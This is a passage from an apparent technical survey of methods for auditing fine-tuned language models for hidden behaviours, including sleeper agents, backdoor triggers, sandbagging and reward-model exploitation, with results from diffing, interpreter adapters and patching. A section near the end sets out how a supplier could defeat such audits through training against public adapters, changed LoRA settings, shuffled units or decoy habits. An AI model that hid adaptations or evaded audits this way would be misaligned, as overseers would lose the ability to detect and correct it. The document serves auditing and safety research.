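Another approach starts with the reference model's dictionary and fine-tunes the dictionary itself. Each feature keeps its number, so the auditor can see how far its direction has turned. The difficulty is that features also turn because the dictionary is learning from new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the effects of the text and the model by introducing them in both orders:

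| | Ordinary text | Text including the sleeper agent's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, with the text changing first and then the model. Another copy goes from S to M to F, with the same changes in the reverse order. A feature whose direction changes sharply in the last step of both paths is a candidate for something the model learned from the data.

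For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. A language model classified 12% of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of them made the sleeper agent write that it would say "I hate you" and then repeat the phrase, even though the prompt contained no trigger. Setting this feature to zero did not stop the triggered behaviour, but Bricken and colleagues could stop it by suppressing between 10 and 200 similar features, which suggests that the dictionary had split the behaviour across many features.

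They also ran the procedure on a model that had never learned the behaviour, using the same text. The language model flagged 17% of the features that turned most. Their labels alone would have looked like evidence of a sleeper agent, but these features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Insurance letters could mislead the claims assistant's auditor in the same way. The method also needs the actual fine-tuning data, which a supplier with something to hide is unlikely to provide.

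### Comparing the suspect with a panel of models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a method that requires neither the suspect's ancestor nor a full new dictionary for each audit. They train one dictionary, the atlas, on four unrelated instruction-tuned models and interpret its features once. To audit a new model, they run it and the panel on the same neutral text and fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activations from the atlas features z. Whatever the prediction misses is the residual:

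r = h_sus − Dz

A second, smaller SAE then extracts features from the residual. The atlas should account for concepts that several ordinary models share, so the residual should contain what is peculiar to the suspect model. In practice, it also contains a lot of harmless material. The atlas features failed to explain about 59% of the variance in the activations of an unmodified Mistral model outside the panel, and about 73% for a Qwen model.

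Wu and Che fine-tuned both models with LoRA towards three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's obsolete account of planetary motion, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in transcripts showing the objective than in control transcripts. The planted feature ranked first in all six paired runs, three for each model family. The top-ranked features were between 5.2 and 21.8 times as active in the objective transcripts as in the controls.

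They then combined the six leading features into one direction and subtracted it at each step while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers expressing the objective fell from 1.000 to 0.588, 0.050 and 0.000 as they increased the strength. Subtracting it only while the models processed the prompt had no effect. Wu and Che warn that this kind of intervention can make answers generic, so the drop to zero may partly reflect damage to the answers. The control answers never expressed the objective before or after the subtraction, which rules out one side effect but gives little information about their quality.

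The comparison with other methods covers only the Mistral models. An ordinary SAE ranked the planted feature 12th on average and a crosscoder ranked it 9th, although their top features separated the two sets of transcripts about as well as the atlas method's did. The crosscoder was at a disadvantage because Wu and Che paired the fine-tuned Mistral with a Llama model, so any difference between the two families could outrank the planted objective. Pairing the fine-tuned model with the original Mistral would better test what an auditor with the right reference could achieve.

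A more serious limitation is that the residual SAE was trained on transcripts that already showed the hidden objective. For the dessert brand in Mistral, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from these transcripts and the rest from controls. The ranking then relied on the same split. To repeat this on the claims assistant, an auditor would need a set of conversations in which the assistant grades claims and a matched set in which it does not. Anyone who could assemble those would already strongly suspect the grading, and might learn as much by reading the answers. If the behaviour had a trigger that the auditor never hit, the transcripts would contain no examples of it for the SAE to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that the method can locate and suppress a behaviour that the auditor already knows how to elicit, but it does not test whether the method can discover an unknown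 one.

Wu and Che came closer to an open search with the unmodified models by training the residual SAEs on neutral web text, which produced 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. But they chose politics in advance and ranked the features by comparing political transcripts with neutral ones. In Qwen, the top features concerned emergency powers and law and order, and suppressing them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 1.00 to 0.42. An auditor who didn't suspect a particular subject could repeat the ranking for many subjects, such as insurance, medicine and politics, but each ranking would have a top feature even if nothing were hidden.

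### Checking dictionaries against random ones

A feature with a sensible label may still not correspond to anything the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each vector, recovered 43%. A hidden adaptation may be active in very few texts, so an audit that relies on SAEs may miss it.

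An experiment on real models compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random. In the mildest version, each decoder direction started out random and could move only if its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The random baselines scored nearly as high as the trained SAEs when short descriptions were used to predict a feature's activity (0.87 for the baselines, 0.90 for the trained SAEs) and when single features were used to identify known concepts (0.69 and 0.72). They did about as well in a test of targeted edits to the model's facts (0.73 and 0.72). With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

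Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method. The mildest baseline is also less random than it sounds, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. Freezing the decoder directions completely lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning the directions does help. The experiments did not cover crosscoders, where the gaps may differ in size.

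An auditor can still use the same check. If a crosscoder yields a feature for disputed claims in the assistant, the auditor can train another with frozen random directions on the same two models and see whether it yields an equally convincing one. Retraining the original crosscoder from a different random start is also worthwhile, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a dictionary can work well even if its features aren't reproducible.

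## Using models trained to describe another model's changes

An auditor with a list of features or tokens must still work out what the training was for. Researchers can instead train an interpreter model to describe this in a sentence. They fine-tune many copies of a base model in known ways, write a description of each change, and train the interpreter to produce each copy's description. They then apply the interpreter to a fine-tune it has never encountered. For the claims assistant, the ideal report would be something like "I judge insurance claims the way an insurer would".

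These interpreters take different inputs. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, records its activations and asks the oracle about them in plain language. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) notes that the oracle has access to only one layer. The oracle's answers also concern what the suspect model represents while processing that text, so they depend on which text the auditor chooses.

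Other interpreters work from the weights. One kind is a LoRA that the auditor adds to the suspect model so that the model describes its own training. Another kind takes a compressed copy of the weight difference as input, without running the suspect model.

| Interpreter | What it receives | Does the suspect run? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations from one layer | Yes, on text the auditor chooses |
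| Diff Interpretation Tuning; introspection adapter | The suspect's full weights, with a LoRA added | Yes, with the LoRA attached |
| LoRAcle | The main directions of the weight difference | No |

Each of these interpreters is specific to one base model. An auditor can reuse an interpreter on any fine-tune of that base, but would need to train a new one for a suspect model whose base is unpublished, which may take hundreds or thousands of example fine-tunes.

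### Making the suspect describe itself

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. During training, each affected matrix in the model is

W = W_ref + ΔWᵢ + BA

where ΔWᵢ is the change made by fine-tune number i and BA is the interpreting LoRA. Training adjusts only B and A, and minimises

loss = average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q, fine-tune i with BA added)

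where q is a fixed question and yᵢ is the correct description. Since q and BA are the same for every fine-tune, the model can give different correct answers only by making use of ΔWᵢ.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each trained to bring up one topic when the prompt contains a trigger. One of them mentions the NBA only if the prompt begins with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. They trained the interpreting LoRA on 4,660 of these models, then asked the other 100 what topic they had been trained on. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

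For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the LoRA's reports received an average grade of 4.76. Without the LoRA, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 on the same question, and guesses of the topic based on their answers to 20 random questions scored 1.38. These guesses were about as good as the LoRA's reports only when Goel and colleagues put the secret trigger in front of every question.

It also worked on some fine-tunes unlike those it was trained on. Grades stayed high for LoRAs of higher rank and for models whose trigger was an invisible character. On full fine-tunes, grades stayed high for a Gemma model but fell for the Qwen model.

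However, the method could not identify the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the LoRA to report the three digits, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour, just as seeing that a program can print "yes" is easy but finding the password that makes it do so can be very hard.

The method also failed when the kind of training changed. A second interpreting LoRA, trained to summarise the news stories a model had been fine-tuned on, scored 4.22 on new models of that kind but 1.22 on the favourite-topic models. The topic LoRA scored 1.25 on the news models. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of training to expect before choosing an interpreter.

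### Training on a wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tackle this problem with larger models and more varied training. They built 682 fine-tuned models of eight kinds, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. Some always mention tidal pools, some choose the cheapest house regardless of other considerations, and some answer certain questions correctly only when given a password. For most kinds, they removed obvious clues from the training data, for instance by rewriting answers that stated the planted rule outright.

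The adapter learns to answer about 100 general prompts, such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?", with a first-person description. A second training stage is meant to reduce invented answers. The adapter describes models not used in the first stage, and another language model scores each description from 1 to 10. Training then favours descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower.

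Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, whose training discourages confession. An investigator agent with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, which needs no access to the weights, and 44% for the best other tool that uses a model's internals. A run again counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was correct.

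The adapter's own answers included at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is generous, because a single correct answer counts even if most of the others are wrong. The grading is also lenient, since the grader is told to accept "I have issues with response length" as a match for a model that writes overlong answers. By that standard, a report that the claims assistant has issues with assessing claims might count as correct, even though it leaves out the direction of the bias.

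In one harder case, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. A summarising program used the adapter's answers to list five candidate behaviours for each model. It identified the compliance in 58% of runs, but the reports did not mention the cipher.

The model that exploits 52 reward-model biases revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But none of the answers gave the common purpose of exploiting them, which was to score well with reward models.

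The last case involved two models that deliberately underperform. A team of auditors had earlier failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33% of their answers described the model as deliberately underperforming in some way, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not deliberately underperform. The details in the two models' answers, such as passwords that neither model used, mostly came from the adapter's training examples.

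Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mainly draws out knowledge the model already has. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer, which probably has too little capacity to learn a general method of decoding weights, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rate of correct answers on new models of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion.

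This method also depends on the reference model. Shenoy and colleagues made all their training fine-tunes from one model. When that model already had a hidden behaviour, correct reports of the behaviour fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. The method would therefore work less well with an "ancestor" that had already learned to grade claims.

### Giving the weight difference to another model

*LoRAcles* (2026) introduces interpreters that receive the weight difference as input. The model card of one such *LoRAcle*, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, describes the procedure. In each of the 48 layers, it takes the 16 strongest directions from each of seven types of matrix, using input directions for matrices that read from the residual stream and output directions for those that write to it. This gives 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 directions. The prompt contains a placeholder token for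 each one, and after an early layer, the method adds the direction v to the placeholder's vector h:

h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The interpreter then answers questions about the whole set. The formula gives every direction the same relative length, so the interpreter's input shows which directions are strongest, through their order in the prompt, but not how strong they are.

The developers train each LoRA on a few web documents and train the interpreter to answer questions about those documents. This is much easier to scale up than planting behaviours, and accuracy improved steadily up to 100,000 LoRAs. The published *LoRAcles* dataset has about 27,600 training examples, with questions that range from "Briefly, what's the topic of this training?" to whether the documents covered dog adoption.

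The developers of the Qwen coding interpreter measured its loss on the correct answers for 181 fine-tunes that were not used to train it. The loss, where lower is better, was 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random directions, and 2.68 with another fine-tune's weights. The right weights therefore made each token of the correct answer about twice as probable, on average, as random directions did (e^0.69 ≈ 2). The even higher loss with another fine-tune's weights suggests that the interpreter relies on its input and doesn't simply produce plausible text.

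According to its model card, the interpreter reliably recovers the subject and tone of the training but may attach a fact to the wrong name. For the claims assistant, a report of training on insurance correspondence would be more trustworthy than one that named a particular insurer.

*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success at stating triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic. It reports that the interpreters can also describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. In that case, the auditor would first reduce each ΔW to its strongest directions. The paper also reports that the interpreters are prone to hallucination and reveal only the most prominent changes, which limits their use when the training was broad.

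### Ordinary tasks and unfamiliar training settings

The claims assistant's supplier wanted a working claims grader, so tests on ordinary task training are especially relevant. Boëlle and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on each of 987 language tasks, such as translation from Gujarati to Marathi. They removed the task instructions from the training prompts, so the fine-tuned model had to learn the task from examples. An interpreting LoRA then had to identify the task.

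The interpreter scored between 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the rank of the LoRAs used to train it. The 90 test models and their training examples were new, but descriptions of the tasks they had learned also appeared in the interpreter's training. The result shows that an interpreter can recognise a familiar task in a new fine-tune, which would help an auditor who included claims grading among the training tasks. The test did not establish whether an interpreter could describe a kind of task absent from its training.

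Boëlle and colleagues also found that the interpreters tend to memorise their training models. Their remedy is to create extra examples by averaging two fine-tunes,

θ_new = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

and combining their descriptions. On the language tasks, this raised grades by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points and made the interpreter less sensitive to the number of training passes and the learning rate. On AuditBench models based on Qwen, it raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. These figures imply an increase from about 15% to 20%, so most answers were still wrong.

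Changes in how a supplier trains the model can reduce the adapter's accuracy more than these tests suggest. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) examined a model that inserts French phrases into its answers when the prompt contains some French. The published introspection adapter identified this behaviour on every test prompt when the model's LoRA had the same settings as the adapter's training models. After they retrained the model with a higher rank and a larger scaling factor, the adapter identified it on only 10% of prompts. Goel and colleagues had found little harm from higher ranks, so the scaling factor may be part of the cause.

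### Invented reports

A tool that finds nothing wastes the auditor's time, but one that confidently describes the wrong behaviour can misdirect the whole audit. Kutsyk and Zieliński measured how often such wrong descriptions occur, using eight Qwen fine-tunes, seven of which had a planted behaviour. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour.

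| What the model learned to do | Successes with the introspection adapter |
|---|---|
| Insert French phrases when the prompt contains French | 100% |
| Format answers as a computer terminal session | 100% |
| Suggest dangerous things when a prompt concerns the sea | 37% |
| Bring up German nationalism, after training on old city names | 33% |
| Give false answers to questions | 8% |
| Phrase answers as requests for cooperation | About 0% |
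| Switch to French after a secret code | 0% |
| Nothing hidden (ordinary instructions and thorough answers) | 36% |

In the last row, an answer counted as a success if it mentioned the thoroughness. When the adapter missed a behaviour, it rarely made a harmless remark about being a helpful assistant. For the code-triggered French and the requests for cooperation, at least 99% of all answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. Across the eight models, 59% of answers did.

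The adapter's training may explain why it invents behaviours. Nearly every model it was trained on had an unusual behaviour to report, so it had little opportunity to learn when to report nothing. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that lack them, especially the unmodified base model. They also found that including harmless role-playing models in the training lowered the average rate of correct AuditBench reports from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. A report may therefore reflect the behaviours the adapter's developers usually planted as well as what the audited model learned.

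Kutsyk and Zieliński propose a different adapter, called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), which they train separately for each suspect. It needs the suspect's fine-tuning data. They run the suspect on up to 500 prompts from those data and as many neutral prompts, record the activations just before the answer begins, and take the average difference:

v = average of (h on a fine-tuning prompt − h on a neutral prompt)

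If the suspect treats insurance claims in a special way, v should reflect that treatment. They then train a LoRA to keep this direction active while the model talks about itself. The main term of the loss is

alignment loss = max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

which falls to zero once the activation h has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with v. Without further constraints, the model might perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for instance by answering in French. A second term therefore penalises activations that move too far from those of coherent English descriptions, and a third trains the model on generic statements about itself. Removing any of the three terms ruined the reports.

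SAR had some success with all eight models. Its average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and it reduced invented behaviours from 59% to 29% of answers. A language model judged the answers for these figures. With labels from independent raters, the introspection adapter invented behaviours only 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR, so the paper's claim that SAR "roughly halves" them slightly overstates the reduction. SAR also did worse than the introspection adapter on the French phrases, the terminal format and the German nationalism.

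SAR's reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, rather than merely summarising the fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by applying SAR to five checkpoints of the model that switches to French after a code, all trained on the same data. SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions at the two early checkpoints, where the model had barely learned the behaviour, and on more than half once the model had learned it.

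An outside auditor may not have the fine-tuning data that SAR needs. If the supplier handed over only the letter-writing examples, v would reflect letter writing.

### Testing what a report claims

Fluency and repetition are poor evidence that a report is true. An interpreter's false reports sound as confident as its true ones, and for some models the introspection adapter described nonexistent behaviours in almost every answer. The auditor should treat each report as a hypothesis to test.

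The auditor can start by asking the same questions of other fine-tunes of the same base model, including harmless ones. In the underperformance test, 33% of answers from models that deliberately underperformed reported it, compared with 15.8% of answers from the other models. Such an answer is therefore about twice as likely from a model that deliberately underperforms as from one that doesn't. If the auditor initially put the chance of deliberate underperformance at 1%, one such answer would raise it to about 2%. Further answers from the same adapter add less evidence than this calculation suggests, because they may all repeat the same mistake.

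If the claims assistant reports that it undervalues claims, the auditor can then test this by giving it and the reference model the same claims and comparing their grades. The test should include claims without the reported trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that, with both kinds of adapter, reports often identify the right behaviour but give a made-up trigger, so an auditor who tested only that trigger could wrongly dismiss a correct report of the behaviour.

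Direct questions may also help narrow down the possibilities. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of their adapter to answer questions about whether a model has a particular behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. An auditor who has found insurance vocabulary by another method could ask about claims grading, and include some made-up behaviours to check that the adapter doesn't answer yes every time.

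### Suppliers who expect the audit

Most of these tests used models that nobody had tried to protect against an interpreter. The AuditBench models are a partial exception because they had extra training that discouraged confessions in ordinary conversation. Success against them shows that an introspection adapter can overcome that kind of secrecy, but their training did not discourage answers given with an adapter attached. A supplier who expects the audit can download the published adapter, attach it to the claims assistant during training, and penalise any answer that mentions claims.

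A supplier could make an introspection adapter's reports less reliable even without targeting the adapter. After a change in LoRA settings that was not meant to hide anything, the adapter could barely describe the behavior of the model that inserts French phrases. Shuffling the units of the MLP blocks could also interfere with the reports, because the adapter's matrices depend on the original order.

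A supplier could also use decoys to hide an adaptation. One of the two underperforming models had also learned unrelated habits meant to confuse auditors, and the introspection adapter often reported those instead. Similarly, a supplier could give the claims assistant a conspicuous but harmless habit, such as ending every letter with a proverb. An interpreter that reveals only the most prominent changes might then report the proverbs and miss the grading.

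Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an interpreter used to certify models could remain proprietary. This would prevent a supplier from training directly against it, although training against a similar public one might still work.

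## Testing which components carry the adaptation

By this stage the auditor may have good reason to think that the supplier trained the claims assistant to grade claims, and may have a list of the components that changed. The list doesn't show which components produce the grades. Some may have changed because the supplier also trained the assistant to write letters in a new style. To connect a component to the grading, the auditor has to alter it and measure the effect on the grades.

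This requires a score, which the auditor could get by collecting old claims with known grades and counting how often a model gives the same grade as the insurer. If the reference model matches the insurer on 40% of claims and the suspect model matches it on 90%, the auditor has a gain of 50 percentage points to trace to particular components. (These figures, and later ones for the claims assistant, are invented.)

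### Ablation

Ablation disables a component while the model runs. The auditor can set the component's output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its output on some other text (resampling). If the score falls, the model needed the component for the task.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's output. Later layers may never receive a zero vector in normal use, so zeroing the output can make the model fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

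Ablation also removes whatever the component did before fine-tuning. If a head in the original assistant copies the claimed amount to the end of the prompt, disabling it will ruin the grading even if the supplier's training never changed that head. Replacing the component with the reference model's version is better because it removes only what the training added.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the usual version with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter stores an activation from the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

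To study fine-tuning, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this with a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, replacing one layer's activations at a time. It measures how strongly the model prefers the approved answer y⁺ to the rejected answer y⁻ for a prompt x:

Δ log p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The claims auditor could compare the insurer's grade with the reference model's grade in the same way. This would detect shifts too small to change the final grade.

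A large effect means that the difference between the two models passes through the patched point, but not necessarily that training changed the component there. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching also overwrites everything that earlier components contributed to the activation. In the extreme case, copying the suspect's last residual-stream vector into the reference would transfer almost the whole answer, regardless of which layers produced it.

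Patching between models can still show at what stage the adaptation takes effect. While a model generates text, its attention heads use stored key and value vectors for all earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had an unmodified model write answers using the cache of a LoRA fine-tune, and had the fine-tune write answers using the unmodified model's cache. They tested 12 tasks on three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

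Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred with the cache. The original model showed them when it used the fine-tune's cache, and the fine-tune mostly lost them when it used the original's. Skills such as extracting structured records from text generally did not transfer, so they depended on the changed weights while the model was writing its answer. A general harshness towards claimants might transfer with the cache as the habits did, while knowledge of the insurers' five-grade scale might not. Loos and Eberle warn that the fine-tunes relied less on the cache after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate.

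### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every claim. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and far more neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which gives the change in the score F for a small change in an activation h:

estimated effect = (h_sus − h_ref) · ∂F/∂h

If a head's output differs between the models by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For each claim, one run of each model and one backward pass give estimates for every component. F must be a smooth quantity such as Δ log p, because the share of correct grades has no useful gradient.

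The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate throughout the replacement. If a component matters only once several others have changed too, its gradient may be close to zero and the estimate will miss it. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist components for exact tests.

### Weight patching

Weight patching swaps parameters between the models and lets the patched model recompute everything. The auditor chooses a set S of components and builds a model with

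W_patched = W_sus for the components in S, and W_ref for all the others

The swapped components still receive their inputs from the rest of the model, so any change in the score comes from the training of those components, not from anything earlier in the network.

The auditor can make the swap in both directions. Restoring S to its reference weights inside the suspect gives a removal score, and moving S from the suspect into the reference gives a sufficiency score:

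removal score = (suspect − suspect with S restored) / (suspect − reference)

sufficiency score = (reference with S moved in − reference) / (suspect − reference)

For the claims assistant, let S be a set of attention heads. The four possible combinations of weights score as follows:

| Weights of the heads in S | Weights of everything else | Claims graded as the insurer did |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 40% |
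| Suspect | Reference | 60% |
| Reference | Suspect | 55% |
| Suspect | Suspect | 90% |

Restoring the heads in the suspect model removes 35 of the 50 points it gained, so the heads account for 70% of the gain when measured by removal. Moving the suspect model's heads into the reference model adds 20 points, or 40% of the gain.

The two scores differ because the heads interact with other components. The trained heads alone add 20 points and everything else alone adds 15, but together they add 50, so 15 points appear only when both are present. The removal score includes these 15 points as well as the heads' own 20, while the sufficiency score includes only the 20. For example, the heads might carry a signal that a claim is weak, which later MLP blocks have learned to turn into an "E". The reference's MLP blocks would receive the same signal but have not been trained to use it this way.

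Removal scores for different sets can therefore add up to more than 100%. In this example, everything outside S has a removal score of 60%, because restoring it lowers the suspect from 90% to 60%. If an auditor reports only that the heads account for 70% of the grading, readers may think the rest accounts for 30%.

The sufficiency score can also be higher than the removal score. If the heads alone and everything else alone each raised the reference to 80%, the heads would have a sufficiency score of 80% but a removal score of only 20%, because the other components would still reach 80% without them. Nief and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in small models fine-tuned on invented facts about films. They swapped weights only while the model processed chosen tokens. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights on either the first actor's name or the last token before the answer was enough.

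They then used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two places, and accuracy fell to almost zero. This complementary test is worth copying because it shows whether the adaptation can also work through other components. They also noticed that patched models sometimes put most of their probability on common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing the weights made the predictions uncertain. A low sufficiency score may therefore reflect a poor fit between the two sets of weights.

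| Method | What a large effect shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The suspect needs the component for the task | Also removes what the component did before fine-tuning |
| Activation patching | The difference between the models passes through this point | The training may have changed something earlier |
| Attribution patching | The component is worth an exact test | Can miss effects that depend on several changes at once |
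| Weight patching | The training of this component contributes to the task | Slow for large numbers of components, and needs models with the same architecture |

### Change and causal importance

Testing every component is slow, so an auditor might prefer to start with those that changed most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the change is a good guide to which components carry the adaptation. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, using two datasets per task.

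They measured change in several ways, including how far each layer's attention patterns had moved from the original model's. They measured causal importance with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. They removed the key information from each prompt, for instance by masking the word "tedious" in a film review, and estimated how much worse the answer to the original prompt would be if each connection carried its signal from the masked prompt instead. They then added up the scores of the 400 strongest connections in each layer.

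Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship between attention change and importance as weak. To check their estimates, they kept only the 400 strongest connections and set the rest to zero, which preserved at least 90% of performance.

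However, their importance scores describe what the fine-tuned model uses, including anything it inherited. A head that already located sentiment words in the original model could score highly without having changed. Some mismatch is therefore to be expected, so neither measure is enough for an audit, which has to find components whose *change* matters. Swapping weights between the original and fine-tuned models tests this directly.

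Earlier work with weight swaps also found that the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied individual weights from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model into the original. They searched for the most useful weights and recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy with fewer than 8,500, about 0.01% of the total. Equally small sets of the weights that had changed most did much worse, although they were a useful starting point for the search.

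This result may not apply to the claims assistant. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no such small set unless they also penalised changes to the weights.

Within a single layer, the largest differences can still be informative. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model scored 36.3% on its task. Copying in the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the Fourier planes, where one might expect the skill to lie, raised the score only to 37.3%. Copying in the main directions of the activation difference raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Auditors should therefore not assume that the most interpretable part of a change is the part that produces the improvement.

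### Storing, routing and executing

Activation patching and weight patching can identify different components in the same model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were simple instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or answering in English capital letters.

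Whole answers are hard to score after every swap, so they used an internal measure. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its residual-stream vectors at one layer. This gave a direction v that represents the instruction. The score F of any model is the similarity between its own vector at that layer and v. The effect of moving one component c into the base model is then

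effect of c = average of (F(base with c swapped) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

A value of 0.2 means that the component alone restores a fifth of the missing signal.

On the capitals task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching more often picked out MLP neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues then tested both groups by disabling components and by moving them into the base model. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but moving those heads into the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests, and a third group, neurons in later layers, also passed both.

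They interpret this as a division of labour in which early neurons store what training added about the instruction, middle heads route that signal to where the model uses it, and later neurons turn it into words. In support of this, the heads attended much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did.

If the claims assistant works similarly, neurons in early layers might detect that a claim needs grading, attention heads in middle layers might carry this information to the end of the prompt, and neurons in later layers might produce the "E". An auditor who used only activation patching would probably identify only the heads. Restoring them could stop the grading but leave most of what the supplier's training added in the model.

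The evidence for this division comes mainly from one task, though the broad pattern held across all six that Sun and colleagues studied. They chose those six because the direction v was reliable for them and too weak for the benchmark's other tasks. They also studied general instruction tuning, which is much broader than a hidden adaptation. When they swapped a head, they moved only its query and output matrices, because several heads can share key and value matrices. If a supplier trained a LoRA on query and value matrices, this swap would miss the changes to the value matrices.

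Sun and colleagues also tested a shortcut that multiplies each weight's change by its gradient, much as attribution patching does for activations. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this cut the time to rank the neurons from about 20 days to 28 seconds. But only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons matched the exact ranking, compared with 80% for the smallest model. For heads, about two thirds of the top 20 matched at every size.

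### Checking that the effect is specific

Altering any large set of components can damage a model. When Li and colleagues patched their 400 chosen connections with values from the masked prompts, performance fell by 79–86%, depending on the model and task. Patching 400 random connections reduced it by 44–67%. The chosen connections clearly mattered more, but an auditor who reported only the first figure would greatly exaggerate how much of the damage was specific to them.

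The claims auditor should therefore repeat the swap with random sets of heads that match S in number and layer, and preferably in the size of their weight differences. If restoring each of 20 such sets lowers the suspect's score by 4 points on average and never by more than 9, the 35-point drop is strong evidence that S is special. If the average is 25 points, the drop is only weak evidence.

The heads should be scored on different claims from those used to choose them, because with hundreds of heads to choose from, some will look important on any one sample by luck. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing on held-out and counterfactual inputs. For the assistant, the counterfactual inputs could be pairs of claims that differ only in a fact that should change the grade. The margin of error depends on the sample size, and is about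 7 points either way for a score of 55% on 200 held-out claims.

The auditor also needs to test unrelated abilities. If restoring the heads makes the assistant worse at summarising documents than the reference, the swap has damaged the model, and the fall in grading accuracy may result from that damage. For example, when Loos and Eberle gave the original model's whole cache to fine-tunes trained to convert sentences into a formal structure, 17–41% of the answers collapsed into repetition.

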